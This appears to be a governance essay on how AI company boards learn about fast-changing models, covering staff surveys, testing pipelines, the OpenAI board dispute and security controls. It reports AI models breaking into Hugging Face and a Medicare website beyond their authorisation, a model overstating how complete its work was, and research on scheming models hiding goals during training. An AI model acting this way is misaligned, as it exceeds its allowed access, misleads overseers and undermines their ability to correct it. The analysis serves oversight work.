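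Staff could see from the survey's title and opening statement which safety level their answers would help to rule in or out, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but worried that people might give safer-sounding answers in a conversation than in a survey. It also doubted that staff can judge how much AI helps them. In its own trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

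METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the model had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of research. Anthropic could also have surveyed more than sixteen people, since it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a study of how its staff used Claude.

By September 2026 Anthropic was relying on a broader impression. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, considers whether the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress. The most important evidence on replacement was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The card gives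 no count of votes. Anthropic no longer ran the older research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human scores on them. It described the model's typical mistakes only in general terms, and it left many of its measures of research speed out of the public version of its August risk report because they were sensitive.

Anthropic has a newer test, CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but seemed to staff somewhat more useful for this work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be a quirk of the test. That may well be right, but a director who saw only the scores would have ranked Opus 5 above Mythos 5.1.

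### Using a judgment without its grounds

Directors who cannot check a researcher's reasoning can still check how accurate the researcher's forecasts are. They could ask staff to give probabilities before an experiment and compare them with the results. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. A researcher who gives each of ten training runs an 80% chance of success, and sees eight succeed, scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

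Some survey questions could work the same way. Anthropic asked about the next three months, so if people had given exact percentages instead of answers like "unlikely", it could have scored everyone's answer by the summer. METR recommended letting respondents give any percentage. But a good record of forecasting training runs is only weak evidence that someone can foresee a rare disaster, and people who know the board will see their scores may prefer easy forecasts.

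Disagreement among the staff is useful even to a director who cannot follow the arguments. A board told only that no one thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold would probably have moved on to the next item. If it had also been told that five of 16 had at first declined to call meeting the threshold unlikely, it would have wanted to know why they changed their minds, and could have asked them without any managers in the room. So the board needs the first answers, given before anyone follows up.

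The weapons laboratories also had experienced designers intensively review every design before it went into production. An AI developer can do the same with safety judgments and tell the board who argued against the conclusion. But colleagues may have the same blind spots, and employees who own stock in the company have a reason to hope that a model is ready.

### When AI does the research

In the September card, Anthropic credited its own use of AI models with helping to maintain its pace of research. As models take on more of this work, more of it ends up in writing. An AI agent works through text, so its instructions, commands and results leave a transcript, and staff have to write down background they would once have explained to a colleague in person. CoBench measures how well a newcomer can do with the written record alone, which is similar to Collins's question about the laser. Mythos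 5.1 scored below the 85% that Anthropic would expect from a full replacement for its research staff. If later models reach that level, either most of the company's troubleshooting knowledge is already in its files or the models have know-how of their own.

But people lose skills they stop using. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a country could in effect "uninvent" nuclear weapons if its designers retired without training successors. A researcher who no longer rescues failing runs will slowly lose the skill, and someone who joins after AI agents have taken over that work may never acquire it. The managers who brief the board would then have complete records but be less able to explain them.

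A model's skill differs from the skills Polanyi described, because a company can copy it exactly by copying the model's weights, while a cyclist cannot hand over the ability to ride. Yet nobody can simply read a model's abilities off its weights. A director can ask the model to explain what it did, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and exaggerated how complete its work was.

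This matters less when someone can check the result without following the work. If an agent rewrites a training program and the new version runs twice as fast with equally good results, nobody needs to know how the agent thought of it. METR's outside testing of Mythos 5.1 found that current models are strongest on tasks like this, which have clear measures of success and plenty of feedback. It is harder to decide whether a change in training has made a model more likely to hide its mistakes, because there may be no reliable test. Suppose an agent runs hundreds of experiments and recommends the change, and a researcher approves it after reading a summary. The weapons designer who passed a scratched part had reasons for the decision, even if they were hard to put into words, but in this case it's possible that nobody at the company does.

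Surveys that ask whether AI could replace researchers can miss how much of the work researchers no longer follow. METR pointed out that if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. Staff could then truthfully say that no model could replace them, although they no longer followed most of the work. Directors without technical training could more usefully ask which important decisions relied on AI work that no employee had checked step by step, and what test the company used instead.

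### Why rivals still catch up

Researchers often move between AI developers, and rivals often match a new model within months. If research knowledge were very hard to pass on, one might expect companies to keep their leads longer.

Some of this knowledge spreads through people, as knowledge of how to build the laser did. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released a competing chatbot about two years later. Sometimes documents are enough. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its method for training a model to reason through problems, and within weeks other teams that already knew how to train models had reproduced the main effect on a small scale. Collins likewise found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had.

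Skilled groups can also work things out for themselves. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that earlier bomb programs helped later ones by showing how hard the task was. Similarly, an AI developer that sees a rival's new model learns that the result is possible.

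Skilled researchers can therefore catch up quickly even when much of the knowledge is tacit. Most outside directors lack those skills, so a former finance chief could not judge whether a result is safe from a paper that lets a rival's engineer reproduce it.

No single company's managers control this knowledge, because researchers at several developers and universities have much of it. A board can hire one of these researchers to question the company's staff and report whether their judgment seems sound. But the people with the most current knowledge are the hardest to hire, because most of them work for rivals or owe a duty of confidentiality to a former employer. Someone who left the field a year ago, including a researcher appointed as a director, may know only how to train the previous generation of models.

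## Models that change between board meetings

Even a director with recent research experience falls behind, because the company keeps changing its models and the board meets only every few weeks or months. The director's knowledge of older models stays accurate, but the board now has to make decisions about newer ones.

### How often boards meet and how often models change

S&P 500 boards meet an average of 7.7 times a year, or once every six or seven weeks. Directors spend around 250 hours a year on each listed company they serve, including committees, reading and travel, according to surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body. A director who spent a tenth of that time on the company's models would have about two hours a month for them.

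Leading developers have recently released a new flagship model about once a quarter. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 three months later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later. Anthropic released at least three major models between February and September 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5, and the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These counts depend on what qualifies as a new model, and they exclude models that only a company's own staff use.

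Models' abilities grow quickly from one release to the next. METR measures them by the length of the software tasks a model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it updated its estimate for the period since 2023 to a doubling every four months or a little more. At that pace, the tasks a model can handle become about 60% longer between quarterly meetings and about seven times as long in a year. A model that can handle longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, but a safeguard that was adequate when models could work alone for an hour may not be adequate when they can work alone for a day.

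Anthropic's trustees meet more often than most boards, reportedly weekly among themselves and as often as every other week with the company's leadership. They also advise the leadership on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effect on society, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The trustees may therefore have fresher information than an outside director who relies on board meetings, but much of it still comes from the company's managers.

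The evidence on whether more frequent board meetings help is discouraging. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015), in *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity*, counted board and committee meetings at between 1,500 and 5,000 American companies a year from 1996 to 2010. Boards became much more active after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and committees' share of the activity rose from 36% to 47%. Companies with more active boards did worse. Because boards meet more when a company is in trouble, the economists tried to isolate the effect of activity by using how busy the same directors had been on other boards. More activity was still associated with worse performance, mainly where committees did much of the work and outside directors had less contact with insiders.

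This was an early draft that counted a short call and a full-day meeting as equal, because companies do not publish how long meetings last. Still, the pattern would make sense at an AI developer, where an extra meeting helps most if someone who has worked on the latest model attends.

Boards get most of their updates on AI from management. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI*, a survey of companies in general, 77% of 69 respondents said their boards had held management briefings or education sessions on AI in the previous six months. Only 26% said their boards had heard from outside experts.

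### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

Suppose half of what a director knows about a model's abilities goes out of date every six months. The share still current after *t* months is then 0.5 to the power *t*/6, so 71% of what the director learned at one quarterly meeting is still current at the next. If half goes out of date every three months, the share is 50%. The table gives the share for other gaps between briefings.

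| Time since the briefing | If half is out of date after six months | If half is out of date after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 95% | 90% |
| Seven weeks | 83% | 69% |
| Three months | 71% | 50% |
| Six months | 50% | 25% |

The first row covers a trustee who sees the leadership every other week, and the second covers a director of a typical S&P 500 company.

The information in board papers is also somewhat old by the time the board meets, because staff have to run the tests, managers have to write up the results, and directors need a few days to read them. If the tests were run a month before the meeting, and half of the information that is still current goes out of date every three months, 79% of it is current at the meeting and 40% at the next quarterly one.

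The six and three months are assumptions, and real knowledge does not go out of date this smoothly. It goes out of date suddenly when staff start using a new checkpoint or give an old one better tools, and hardly at all in between. A correct test result for one set of weights under one set of conditions stays correct for them, so the director's difficulty is knowing which statements in an old paper no longer apply to the models in use. A director who knows 71% of the facts and realizes the rest are missing can ask about them, but one who believes all of the old paper has no reason to ask.

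### Why a release decision can come too late

A board could try to solve this by focusing on releases. The company would bring the directors the latest test results each time it wanted to launch a model, and they could ignore the versions in between. This would fit the directors' formal powers and limited time.

A model can do harm long before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. They acted on their own during OpenAI's safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A board vote on whether to release the finished model would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

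Until recently, outside testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. A model that staff already use might also interfere with the training of its successor, or set up a copy of itself that the company does not control. The severity of the damage would depend partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. Testers who receive only the finished model learn little about these procedures.

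A final test cannot prevent something that happened before it, though it could prevent a repeat if the finished model had the same tendency. It is less certain whether an earlier checkpoint can reveal a problem that the final one hides. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not want. A scheming model would escape detection only if it misbehaved solely when it could get away with it and the developer could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. An early checkpoint might not yet meet both conditions. It might show the bad goal openly, and later training might then teach the model to hide it.

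Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary use, so nobody knows for sure how to test for one. Apollo also has a commercial interest in this view, because it intends to review training runs itself. But an early check does not need to be much better than a later one to be worth having, since it can run while training continues. Testing the final checkpoint delays the launch, so managers have a reason to keep that test short.

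A board's review is most useful before staff give a new model access to the company's systems or the internet. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could use its power over safety procedures at that stage, but only if it knew that the model existed and what staff planned to do with it. A board that reviews models only at release would normally learn this weeks or months later.

### How long testers get before a release

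The time available for testing has shrunk, even for risks that a final test could catch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months. Axios reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks. Access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days.

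This evidence comes mostly from testers' own accounts, and testers have reason to want more time. These accounts do not show how much the average testing window has changed, and the 2025 report makes clear that very short windows are not new. Many testers also share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits the number of requests, so they reach the cap before they finish. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise finds that METR, Apollo and the US government's AI testing center lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

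Testing time matters most for rare behavior. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one out of 1,000 attempts at a task, and that the developer caps a tester at 300 attempts a day. The tester has a 45% chance of seeing the behavior at least once in two days, and a 95% chance in ten. If the tester never saw it, a board paper could truthfully report that testing found no dangerous behavior, but that finding would be much weaker evidence after two days than after ten. Directors without technical training can take this into account if managers put the number of attempts and the days of access beside each result.

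A board can also easily miss a short testing period. If it met 7.7 times a year at random times, a five-day test would include a meeting only about one time in nine. Otherwise, directors would see the results before the launch only if the company sent them separately or called a special meeting.

### What goes out of date slowly

The test scores in a board paper go out of date quickly, partly because models outgrow the tests. Many models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests barely distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of one such test, which would need software flaws that nobody has published. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. When a developer replaces a test, last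 quarter's scores lose most of their use to directors, because the new scores measure something else.

Other facts about a company change more slowly. These include its procedures, such as who can stop a training run and whether staff must report a model's misbehavior within a day, and its incentives, such as whether researchers' bonuses depend on meeting launch dates. A director may also learn over several years which managers bring up bad news without being asked.

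The difference affects how a director should spend the two hours a month. Suppose a director serves for three years, and half of what there is to know about a procedure goes out of date in three years, compared with three months for a test score. If an hour on either is equally useful at first, the hour on the procedure is six times as useful over the director's whole term. The test score would have to be six times as useful on the first day to make up for it. That may well be true just before a vote, because the decision depends on the score, but it rarely is in a quarter with no decision to make.

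Directors should therefore mostly study procedures, incentives and people, and leave the scores until a vote is near. Incentives are easiest to judge when they conflict with safety. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. A director can find this out more easily than an investor, and could ask what happened the last time a safety concern threatened to delay a launch in a weak quarter, and who gave way.

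Directors can check managers' reliability against records by seeing which promises in last year's board papers came true. They can also compare when staff discovered a problem with when the board heard of it. A manager who took two months to report a failure in one model may well do the same with the next. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker recalls. Right or wrong, that judgment was about a manager's reliability, so a new model would not have made it out of date.

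But this knowledge is lost when people leave. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board after he returned. Two of the four trustees of Anthropic's trust in October had joined since July. Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn. New members have to learn the procedures and form a view of the managers from scratch, unless their predecessors wrote down their conclusions and reasons.

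A procedure can also stop working while its description stays accurate. A company may run its tests on isolated computers as it did a year ago, but a more capable model may find a way out. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you". So for each important safeguard, a director should ask what abilities a model would need to defeat it, and how the company would notice that a model had them.

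The answers can also help the board learn about changes to a model between meetings. Managers can agree in advance to tell the directors within days when a checkpoint reaches such a level, or when staff first give a new model access to the internet. Continuous outside assessment would show whether managers were keeping to the agreement. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends this kind of assessment, with published reports at least every quarter.

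Under Apollo's proposal for reviewing training runs, staff would record anything worrying they saw during training and what they did about it, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint or adding new training data. Each fix may be reasonable on its own, but many of them together can teach a model to look well behaved without making it so. Nobody yet knows how many fixes are too many, so a director could not judge the total, but could use the record to ask why staff chose a particular fix and whether anyone checked that it had worked.

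## Internal safety tests that reach directors through management

Outside directors do not run safety tests and seldom talk to the people who do. By the time a result reaches them, engineers have chosen the test and its settings, managers have summarized the outcome, and an executive has usually acted on it. At each stage, someone can leave out a detail a director would have wanted, often without meaning to hide anything.

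### From the test bench to the committee

Suppose the model that solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks belongs to OpenAI. Someone had to choose those 40 tasks. A hacking test might use puzzles from student competitions, copies of company networks, or a hunt for unknown flaws in popular software, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose the model has an even chance of staying below the danger threshold on each of three equally sensible tests. If the results are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of staying below the threshold on at least one. A paper could accurately report only that test, so a director has to ask which other tests the staff ran or considered.

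Staff then try to get the model's best performance, a process testers call elicitation. They can give it better tools, more time or several attempts at each task. Suppose the model always solves 10 of the tasks, solves each of another 10 one time in five, and never solves the rest. It will solve about 12 with one attempt at each task and about 19 with ten. The higher number is closer to what a patient criminal could get out of the model.

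Tools can matter even more. In 2024 Google security researchers gave language models a debugger, a code browser and more room to reason. The top score on one set of tasks from Meta's published hacking test rose from 5% to 100%. Elicitation takes skilled staff time and may delay a launch, and doing less of it makes a model look safer.

The staff also have to choose which checkpoint to test, because waiting for the final one would delay the launch until the tests were done. In the Financial Times's 2025 report on short testing times, a former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were basically identical to what it launched.

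The version of a model that a company tests can differ considerably from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public popularity ranking, where it came second. The released version placed far lower. The ranking did not measure safety, but a director who sees a safety score next to a product name likewise cannot tell from those alone which version was tested.

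Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" hacking ability if, roughly, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. No test score measures that directly, so staff set a mark on each automated test in advance, and a score above it suggests that the model may have reached the High threshold. If the mark were 15 out of 40, the model would score below it with one attempt per task and above it with ten. Staff can also use this discretion to be cautious. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do serious harm.

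Staff then write up the results. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks produce 400 transcripts, some of them very long, and the write-up might say only that the model solved 12 tasks against a threshold of 15. That leaves out the number of attempts, the tools the model had, the checkpoint tested, and the near misses, which a specialist would probably read first.

At OpenAI the write-up goes to the Safety Advisory Group. Its members can follow the technical details and ask for more tests, so this review is probably the best chance to catch a weak result. But they work for the company, and under the April 2025 framework the company's leadership appointed them. If the group splits five to four, it may still send up a single recommendation that leaves out the four objections.

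In Stokel-Walker's account, Altman or someone he designates then decides. The chief executive weighs things the advisory group does not, such as a rival's launch date, and may accept a risk that the group wanted to reduce. The 2025 framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A director who sees only the decision cannot tell whether it was based on the safety evidence or on competition.

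OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leaders would brief its Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. So the people who want to release a model describe the evidence to the directors who can stop the release. The directors can ask for more evidence, but they have to know what to ask for.

Even if the engineers write down that the score depended on the number of attempts, that caveat still has to make it through the write-up, the advisory group's recommendation, the executive's decision and the briefing. If it has an 80% chance of getting through each stage, the committee has a 41% chance of hearing it. The real odds surely vary, since people are more likely to drop a caveat that complicates a launch than one that supports it.

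### What a director loses when tests stay unpublished

A company may have good reasons not to publish a test. The tasks could end up in the training data of future models, and a description of a successful attack could help a criminal. But directors then lose the help of people outside the company in understanding the test.

Outsiders cannot repeat an unpublished test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored above 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When o3 came out the following April, Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, measured about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and on a different set of problems, so neither number was necessarily wrong. But the released model was weaker than the announcement had suggested, and people learned this only because someone outside OpenAI had both the problems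 and the model. Outsiders have neither when only staff can use a model.

Directors also lose the ability to compare companies. A score of 12 tasks out of 40 would be more informative if a director knew that a rival's model had solved 30, or that the rival counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. Running the company's own tests on rivals' public models would partly solve this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when each ran its safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A board could ask managers for such a comparison at every major release.

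The biggest loss when safety tests stay internal may be outside criticism. When a developer publishes a long safety report, academics, journalists and rivals' employees read it and point out flaws. If twenty of them spend five hours each, that is 100 hours of mostly skilled reading. A director who spends two hours a month on the company's models would need more than four years to match it, and can read the resulting criticism in an evening. Some critics will be mistaken or hostile, but the director can put their objections to managers and judge the answers. METR found the unanswered question in Anthropic's staff survey by this kind of close reading.

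In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release new frontier models, though they may withhold trade secrets. Critics can test the reasoning in a summary, but they can't see what it omits. Outsiders also see little of how a company handles its tests internally. "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed," Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker, because the law requires companies to publish so little.

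### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022 and 2023

A lawsuit by Elon Musk made OpenAI's record in these two years unusually public. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the jury heard from four people who had seen how information reached the board. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outside directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Shivon Zilis was a director until 2023. Rosie Campbell worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024.

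Musk's lawyers relied on this testimony, and not all of the witnesses were neutral. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Toner and McCauley had lost a public fight with Altman. Campbell was less one-sided and conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than Musk's AI company's.

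When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner was not surprised, having grown "used to the board not being very informed about things". But Zilis testified that the whole board voiced "extreme concern" that the launch had happened "without any semblance of board communication", and this was the first worry about Altman that Zilis raised inside the company.

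Managers often launch products without asking the board, and few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But the nonprofit board existed to oversee the business on safety grounds, and it could not ask what tests OpenAI had run on a product it did not know was coming.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft put a version of the unreleased GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a letter to Sam Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes.

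Campbell testified that this model did not pose a huge risk. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell objected to the precedent, because the company would need reliable review procedures once its models became more powerful. A review might well have approved the test, but nobody knows whether skipping the review was harmless until someone does it, and a board that never hears of the lapse cannot fix the procedure.

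In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. In Hagey's account, Toner asked for proof and found that the committee had approved only one. This is the clearest of the disputes, because a document could show whether the committee had approved the other two. It is also the one in which an outside director's question worked, since Toner could check the claim without judging whether the features were safe.

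A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. McCauley gave a similar account. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* links McCauley's version to a launch in India, but other accounts place the Indian test a year earlier and describe a different model, so the article may have merged two episodes.

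By the autumn of 2023 the outside directors had stopped relying on what Altman told them. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust his word, according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner testified that the path to the dismissal started when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, got in touch to discuss his serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and colleagues. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that after some discussions Adam D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, or perhaps D'Angelo alone, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent the directors a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

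The directors now had evidence that had not passed through the chief executive, but some of it was secondhand, and an unhappy executive had chosen what to include. Sutskever had obtained many of the memo's screenshots from Murati. Murati then wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return, to keep the company from falling apart.

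Directors who had received the full safety reviews would not have found them very rigorous. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Altman's answers, the outside review and the verdict

Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," according to DW. He also doubted that a lack of candor was the board's full reason for dismissing him (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026).

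According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Altman also complained that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain further. He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with them.

These accounts, like Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), deal with honesty in general and include no response from Altman on the Indian test or the three features. At a conference in Geneva in May 2024, Altman had disagreed with Toner's recollection of the ChatGPT launch, called it a low-key research preview, and said he had talked with the board about release plans. Both could be right if the board had discussed releasing a chatbot but nobody told it the date.

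The law firm WilmerHale examined the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and in March 2024 attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Toner had already given much the same explanation in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Fortune (2023) summarized.

According to that finding, the directors did not dismiss Altman over a belief that a particular model was dangerous. They knew too little about the safety reviews to be well placed to judge that. The episode still bears on safety, since two of the disputed statements were about those reviews. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders cannot check what the firm concluded about each incident. Zilis testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

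The trial did not settle these disputes either, though the witnesses gave their accounts under oath. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

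### A breach that Australia heard about 84 days later

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model studying the cost of public healthcare in Australia entered parts of a Medicare statistics website that the government says were not public. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public two weeks later and said OpenAI had taken too long, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported.

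OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traced the government's own delays through emails and text messages.

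These dates don't establish when OpenAI's directors learned of the breach. Public argument has focused on when Australia knew, and it remains unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee heard before Services Australia did. What the board ought to fix depends on the answer. If staff did not notice the access until late summer, OpenAI's monitoring was too slow, and the committee could not have known earlier. If staff knew in June and the committee heard in September, the reporting line to the board failed. If the committee knew in June, the directors share the blame for the delay.

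### Missing reports and wrong ones

In a 2024 podcast quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of "withholding information", "misrepresenting things" and, in some cases, lying outright. Withholding information and misrepresenting it do different damage, and a director needs different defenses against each.

Suppose that a release has a 25% chance of a defect that would cost 100, and that stopping it costs 20. Directors who hear nothing about a safety review would stop the release, because they expect to lose 25 by approving it. A manager then tells them that the model has passed a type of review that catches half of all defects and never flags a sound model. If that is true, the chance of a defect falls to about 14% and approving is right. If nobody did the review, the chance is still 25%, and the directors lose 5 more on average by approving a release that they would otherwise have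 stopped.

In this example, management does just as much harm by not telling the directors about the release itself. The directors never get to decide, so the launch goes ahead and the average loss is 25.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that withholding information can fail to conceal it. Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely and higher scores safer. The directors know that the test took place, and managers can withhold the score but cannot lie about it. If the directors treat a missing score as an average one, 50, every manager with a better score will report it. The directors then realize that the missing scores are all below 50 and average 25, so managers with scores between 25 and 50 will report theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until managers have reason to withhold only the worst score.

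This works only if directors know that the test exists and can trust the score they receive. OpenAI's directors did not know about the launch of ChatGPT, so they had no reason to ask why they had seen no safety results for it. In the dispute over the three features, they knew of the review but, if Hagey's account is right, were told the wrong outcome.

A board can spot missing reports by keeping a complete list of the company's models, including those that only staff use. The list would show when each model had its safety review and when anyone outside the testing team first used it. Directors could then ask about any model with a missing date or a review dated after first use. Compiling the list would take little work, since the company's engineers need most of the same information to run the models.

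Directors cannot tell from the list alone whether an entry is wrong. To find out, they need the reviewers' own record of their decisions, including any conditions and dissents, sent to them without rewording by managers. They need no technical training to compare that record with what managers said. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofit boards, made a similar point. When a lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI, he replied that he did not need to in order to judge a board's responsibilities.

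Neither document would have helped much in India if Microsoft had acted without telling the OpenAI staff who kept the records. A board whose company shares its models with partners would need the contract to require those partners to report first use as well.

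## Security rules that restrict who may know what

Directors can check a manager's account against the reviewers' own records only if the company lets them see those records. AI developers keep some of their most valuable information from most of their own staff, usually for good reasons, so it is hard for an outside director to object when a manager cites security to avoid an awkward question.

### What developers lock down

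A developer guards a model's weights most closely, because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, set out five levels of security for weights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

Developers also guard their training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to cover them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival that stole two years of such improvements could therefore match a model's performance using about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. Methods are harder to protect than model weights, which a company can keep on a few servers,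 because a researcher can give away a method in one conversation. The main defense is compartmentalization, limiting each piece of information to the people who need it for their work.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Limits on who knows a training method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No special limits |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
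| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Each compartment has a codeword and a list of names, which software enforces |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Each compartment has its own encryption keys and independent security tests |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to choose its security level. The specialists they consulted largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about whether the protection at higher levels justifies slower research.

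Developers keep unreleased models secret because of competition and because a new model may have abilities that nobody outside the company is ready for. They also restrict knowledge of security flaws that their models find, since anyone who learns of a flaw can exploit it until someone fixes it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve any access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which gave staff more time to notice a theft. It aimed these controls mainly at attackers not backed by a state.

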